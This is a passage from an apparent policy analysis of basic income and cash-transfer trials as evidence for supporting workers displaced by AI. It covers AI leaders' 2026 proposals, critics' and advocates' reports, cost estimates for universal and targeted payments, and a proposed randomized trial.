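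Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly distinguishes partial job loss from much larger job loss. The company, which builds some of the AI systems that may displace workers, favors expanded unemployment insurance in a milder scenario, and lasting income replacement for a large share of the workforce if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. If cash payments led people to work less, that would still be a real drawback in the milder case. It would matter much less in the extreme case, where the harm of being without work would matter more. A government might have to choose a policy before it knew which case it faced, because a rise in unemployment among office workers could be the start of either.

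## What can planners for AI job loss take from the trials?

In 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, said that people may need income that doesn't come from a job. They disagree about what form it should take, and the trials provide much better evidence for some of their ideas than for others.

### What AI leaders proposed in 2026

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to begin by protecting jobs. He suggests measures such as wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he expects a significant part of the workforce to need long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains could pay for it.

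The trials suggest that cash would reduce hardship among people with no other income. Planners can learn little from them about long-term support that replaces most of a middle-class wage, because nobody has tested it. Amodei also writes that meaning, purpose and agency are "ultimately more important" than money, but that policy can't directly provide them. The Austrian job guarantee, a public program, is evidence against the second claim, because the people it gave work to felt more recognized by others.

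Altman, who helped fund the Texas and Illinois trial, no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he now favors public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a stake in what AI produces. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes another interview in which he asks for "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates".

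The closest evidence comes from Alaska's oil dividend and the Eastern Cherokee casino payments, which both share the returns on a common asset. The casino payments had no detectable effect on parents' employment, but the evidence from Alaska is mixed. Jones and Marinescu found no fall in employment, while a 2018 study by Feinberg and Kuehn, cited by Corinth and Mayhew, estimated that a 10 percent rise in income reduced labor supply by as much as 1.8 percent. Both payments were too small to live on and varied from year to year. A displaced worker whose payment shrank whenever AI companies had a bad year would have less of the security that may have helped recipients in Finland and Germany. A share of computing power would also lose value if computing became cheaper.

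Altman also thinks owners would feel they were participating in AI's growth. Researchers could test this by paying two groups the same amount and telling one that the money is a benefit and the other that it is a return on shares they own.

Musk has called for a "universal high income" paid through federal checks, and predicts that nobody will need to save. These statements don't specify an amount or a source of funding. The most favorable evidence for a generous payment comes from the German trial, in which €1,200 a month clearly improved mental health. But recipients saved more than a third of the money, and those savings may be one reason they felt secure.

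*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by two economists at Google DeepMind, evaluates eleven policies on how much agency they would give people, how well they would protect people's welfare, how feasible they are and whether they would work in different AI futures. A related Google DeepMind paper with the same title uses an automated method to assess 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax. The cash transfer trials help assess effects on agency and welfare. They can't show which policies would work in a future with few jobs, because they all took place in economies where most adults could find work.

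### What critics and supporters leave out

In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (2026), Joshua Bandoch of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Kevin Corinth urge the new Democratic Congress to reject a universal basic income. They argue that it would cost trillions of dollars a year, bring back inflation and weaken the incentive to work.

The evidence on work comes largely from Corinth's earlier paper with Hannah Mayhew, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. In the four largest American pilots, a payment that raised household income by 10 percent reduced employment by about 1.8 percent on average. Corinth and Mayhew also cite larger effects elsewhere, including a finding that American lottery winners earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. An earlier AEI article by a colleague quotes Corinth's argument that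 short pilots probably understate the effect of a permanent national policy.

But Corinth and Mayhew also warn against using the pilots to predict such a policy's effects, because even the best of them ran during the pandemic or soon after it. Their averages leave out the German trial, which found no fall in employment, and don't count any gains in wellbeing. The American pilots provide no evidence for the inflation argument because they were too small to affect national prices. Inflation would also depend on whether the government borrowed the money or raised it through taxes.

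The main case for the other side comes from the Economic Security Project, which argued in an August 2026 report that cash helps most during transitions such as a layoff. Its best evidence is from Philadelphia, where a lottery gave 301 families on waiting lists for housing aid a monthly cash subsidy for rent. Two years later, 3.0 percent of them had been homeless, compared with 6.9 percent of families who got no subsidy. This is good evidence for giving cash to people with an urgent need, but the families had been waiting for housing aid, so it doesn't show that cash works best right after a sudden change.

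The evidence on job loss is weaker. The report cites four pilots on work disruption, but none chose people because they had just been laid off. The pilots paid young parents in Baltimore, working families in Tacoma, people facing barriers to employment in Seattle and student parents in Santa Fe. In Baltimore, recipients were more than twice as likely as controls to apply for college or training. The report says employment among Seattle recipients rose from 37 to 66 percent, but gives no figure for similar people who weren't paid.

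Some of the report's other examples have the same problem. In one, homelessness fell from 13 to 1 percent among young people in New York who had left foster care and received cash. But according to an endnote, a separate evaluation found that recipients and a control group used homeless shelters at similarly low rates.

The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. Of the four largest pilots, it cites only the one in Texas and Illinois, and only for the finding that single parents were less likely to work two jobs and spent more time with their children. It doesn't mention that overall employment fell there. It also says that in almost every study, people who cut their hours used the time for their families, but phone diaries from the Texas and Illinois pilot showed that most of the extra time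 went to leisure.

### What $1,000 a month for every adult would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, a little under half of what the federal government spent in 2025. Kearney and Mogstad's 2019 paper *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* similarly estimated that paying every adult $10,000 a year would take more than half of the federal budget at the time.

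The net cost is smaller, because many people would pay some or all of the money back in tax. Suppose ten people represent the adult population, each standing for 27 million adults. Two have no income, and the others have $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $45,000, $60,000, $80,000, $110,000 and $245,000. Their average income is $60,000, so an extra 20 percent tax on all income would raise $12,000 per adult, enough to pay for the program.

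Someone with $30,000 would pay $6,000 in extra tax and come out $6,000 ahead. Someone with $60,000 would break even, and someone with $110,000 would lose $10,000. The gains of everyone who comes out ahead add up to $1.38 trillion a year, which is the amount the program moves from richer to poorer people. The other $1.86 trillion goes back to the people who paid it.

| Design | Paid out per year | Net gain to recipients |
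|---|---|---|
| Every adult, funded by a 20 percent income tax | $3.24 trillion | $1.38 trillion |
| Payment shrinks by 20 cents per dollar of income | $1.38 trillion | $1.38 trillion |
| Payment shrinks by 50 cents per dollar of income | $0.89 trillion | $0.89 trillion |
| $12,000 for unemployed people only, at 10 percent unemployment | $0.20 trillion | $0.20 trillion |
| 60 percent of a $60,000 wage for the same people | $0.61 trillion | $0.61 trillion |

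The first two designs leave people with the same amount of money if the government taxes income above $60,000 at 20 percent. The second, a negative income tax, looks less than half as expensive because the government doesn't send out money it would then take back. Critics who quote the full $3.24 trillion therefore overstate how much the policy would redistribute. But under either design, most people would keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earned, and tax revenue would fall short if they worked less as a result.

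Withdrawing the payment faster saves money but reduces how much poor people gain from working. If the payment shrinks by 50 cents per dollar earned, a person who takes a $20,000 job gains $10,000 before other taxes, compared with $16,000 under the first two designs.

Paying only unemployed people is much cheaper. The last two rows assume a labor force of 170 million, with 17 million people out of work. Even replacing 60 percent of a $60,000 salary would cost less than a fifth as much as paying every adult $12,000. But the cost would rise with unemployment, just as revenue from wage taxes fell. The government would also have to decide who counts as unemployed, which is hard when people have stopped looking for work or never found a first job.

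Amodei's proposed taxes on companies would have to raise far more than corporate taxes do now to fund the universal payment. The federal corporate income tax brings in roughly half a trillion dollars a year, about a third of the payment's net cost. Amodei expects rapid growth from AI to expand the tax base. If AI displaced workers without greatly increasing profits, the tax base would not grow enough to cover the rest.

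### How should a government design the payment?

None of the trials provides strong evidence about displaced workers in a rich country, but some of their lessons are more likely than others to apply to these workers.

There is moderate evidence that a government can stop requiring long-term unemployed people to look for work without reducing employment. Finland did this for its trial, and recipients worked as much as the control group in the first year. The evidence that it improved their mental health is weaker. Requiring people to search for work also makes less sense when there are few jobs to find. Some American conservatives instead want to attach conditions to payments. *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That* (Santens, 2026) describes a white paper, promoted by former House speaker Paul Ryan, that proposes pilots with spending controls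 and rules about behavior. Santens campaigns for basic income and opposes the plan. The pilots would be more useful if they included a group that got the same money without the rules.

Kenya provides moderate evidence that a lump sum is better than monthly payments for starting a business in a poor village. But monthly payments seem safer for most displaced workers, who have bills to pay every month. Evidence from rich countries comparing the two is weak. In Newark, New Jersey, the share of participants in unstable housing fell from 15 to 4 percent among those paid regularly and from 29 to 9 percent among those paid in lump sums. The two groups started from very different levels, so these figures don't show which method worked better. Lump-sum recipients made larger moves, including out of abusive relationships. A government could pay monthly but let people draw several months' money early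 to relocate or retrain.

No trial has compared a flat sum with a share of a person's former wage. The Pennsylvania layoff study suggests that lost earnings cause much of the long-run harm of displacement, which supports linking payments to former wages. But wage-linked payments give the most to people who earned the most, and nothing to graduates who never got a job. A flat minimum with a temporary wage-linked supplement would cover both displaced workers and these graduates, though nobody has tested that either.

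There is moderate evidence on how the length of payments affects investment, but only weak evidence on how it affects wellbeing. Kenyans promised twelve years of payments started more businesses than those promised two, but the two groups had about the same levels of depression while both were being paid. A time limit is riskier for people whose occupation has disappeared, because they may have no job to return to when the money stops.

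The refugee trial in Bangladesh is good evidence that work can improve wellbeing in ways that cash doesn't, although conditions there were very different from those of an American office worker. Two newer papers reach similar conclusions about job loss from AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) finds that workers place significant value on their jobs beyond the pay, and concludes that displaced workers will need income support, but that it probably won't be enough. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research, suggests guaranteeing jobs, even with much shorter hours, and argues that volunteering can provide some of the same benefits.

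The evidence for combining cash with services such as training is weaker. Los Angeles has paid $1,000 a month to community college students training for healthcare jobs, and New Mexico is trying the same with adults training for healthcare, construction and renewable energy. These programs make sense if those fields keep hiring. The Economic Security Project cites "emerging evidence" that optional services make cash more effective, but showing this would require a trial that gives some people cash and others the same cash with services.

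### When should a society stop relying on work for income?

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) considers what a society should do if machines become able to replace human labor and drive down wages. Their slides, *Non-Existent Future of Work* (2023), begin with one person who can earn a wage *w* by working full-time and also receives an income *T* from a government payment or investments. The person needs to consume at least *c₀* to survive. Their welfare is *u*(*c* − *c₀*) + *v*(1 − *ℓ*), where *c* is their consumption and *ℓ* is the share of time they work. The first term is the benefit of consuming more than the minimum, and the second is the benefit of free time.

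This leads to four possible situations:

- If *w* + *T* is less than *c₀*, the person can't survive even by working full-time.
- If *T* alone is less than *c₀* but *w* + *T* is enough, the person works out of need.
- If *T* is more than *c₀* and the wage is high enough, the person works out of choice.
- If *T* is more than *c₀* and the wage is too low to be worth the lost free time, the person stops working.

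The wage below which people stop working rises with *T*, their income without work, because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. Suppose Dana needs $10,000 a year to survive (*c₀*) and gets $30,000 without working (*T*). If she values consumption and free time equally, with logarithmic utility for each, she will work only if the full-time wage is above *T* − *c₀*, or $20,000 a year. Her job at $15 an hour pays about $31,000, so she keeps working, though perhaps for fewer hours. She would stop if AI pushed her wage down to $15,000 a year, or if her income without work rose to $45,000, which would raise the threshold to $35,000.

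Korinek and Juelfs find that it is best for society to phase out work gradually as machines produce more income and human labor becomes less valuable. People with low productivity and low job satisfaction should stop first, because they give up the least and gain the most from free time. Many welfare systems do the opposite and push people with low productivity into work.

In the model, work becomes optional only once people's other income covers their basic needs. A payment of $12,000 a year is below the official US poverty line of about $16,000 for one person. If wages collapsed before payments rose, people would fall into the model's first situation, unable to support themselves with or without a job. A government therefore needs a way to collect and distribute the income from machines before wages fall very far.

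The conclusion about who should stop working first depends on strong assumptions. Charoenwong points out in *Discussion of "Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work"* that it is utilitarian, meaning the goal is the highest total welfare. It also assumes that society can divide work and income in whatever way is best, which requires knowing how much each person produces and how much they like their job.

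In the one-person version, work has no value apart from pay. Including job satisfaction is more realistic, but satisfaction may be a poor guide to what people would lose if they stopped working. The findings on refugees in Bangladesh and German pensioners suggest that much of the value of work comes from meeting other people's expectations. If many people stopped working at once, those expectations could weaken, making it easier to stop. Individuals could also underestimate how much they would miss a job they complain about, because they overlook the value of meeting those expectations.

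Low pay is also a bad way to identify people who would be happy to stop working. *What is Work For?* found that low earners were about as likely as high earners to be attached to work for reasons other than money, and blue-collar workers about as likely as white-collar workers. A government that phased out low-paid work first would take jobs from many people who valued them.

### The missing trial

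A trial that answered the main questions would recruit people soon after they lost their jobs to AI. It would randomly assign them to ordinary unemployment benefits, a flat $1,000 a month, a payment of perhaps 60 percent of their former wage, or that same wage-linked payment plus the offer of a part-time job. Payments would need to last at least five years, since some effects in Texas and Illinois changed considerably between the first year and the third. In some towns, every displaced worker should be eligible, so that researchers could see whether being out of work is easier when neighbors have lost their jobs too.

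Such a trial would be expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations in wellbeing, researchers would need about 700 people in each group. Paying 700 people $36,000 a year (60 percent of a $60,000 wage) for five years would cost $126 million. If the lottery picked whole towns, the groups might have to be twice as large, because people in the same town have a lot in common. One wage-linked group would then cost about $250 million, more than six times what the Texas and Illinois trial paid out.

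No trial that combines these features appears to be running or planned as of early December 2026. The most likely source of money is Anthropic, which has committed $200 million to a fund for "major research trials" and evaluations of promising policies. The company has said a first pilot is coming but has not said whom it will pay, and Fortune (2026) found few details when the fund was announced. Supporters in Congress have proposed a federal guaranteed income pilot, but Medill on the Hill (2025) describes strong opposition to such programs in Republican-led states, including a lawsuit by Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton to block a county's payments.

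A government that is expanding support for displaced workers anyway could learn much of the same at lower cost. Most expansions can't reach everyone at once, so it could choose at random which regions or industries start first, as the researchers in Austria did with individual start dates. Those still waiting would serve as the control group, and the main extra expense would be the surveys.
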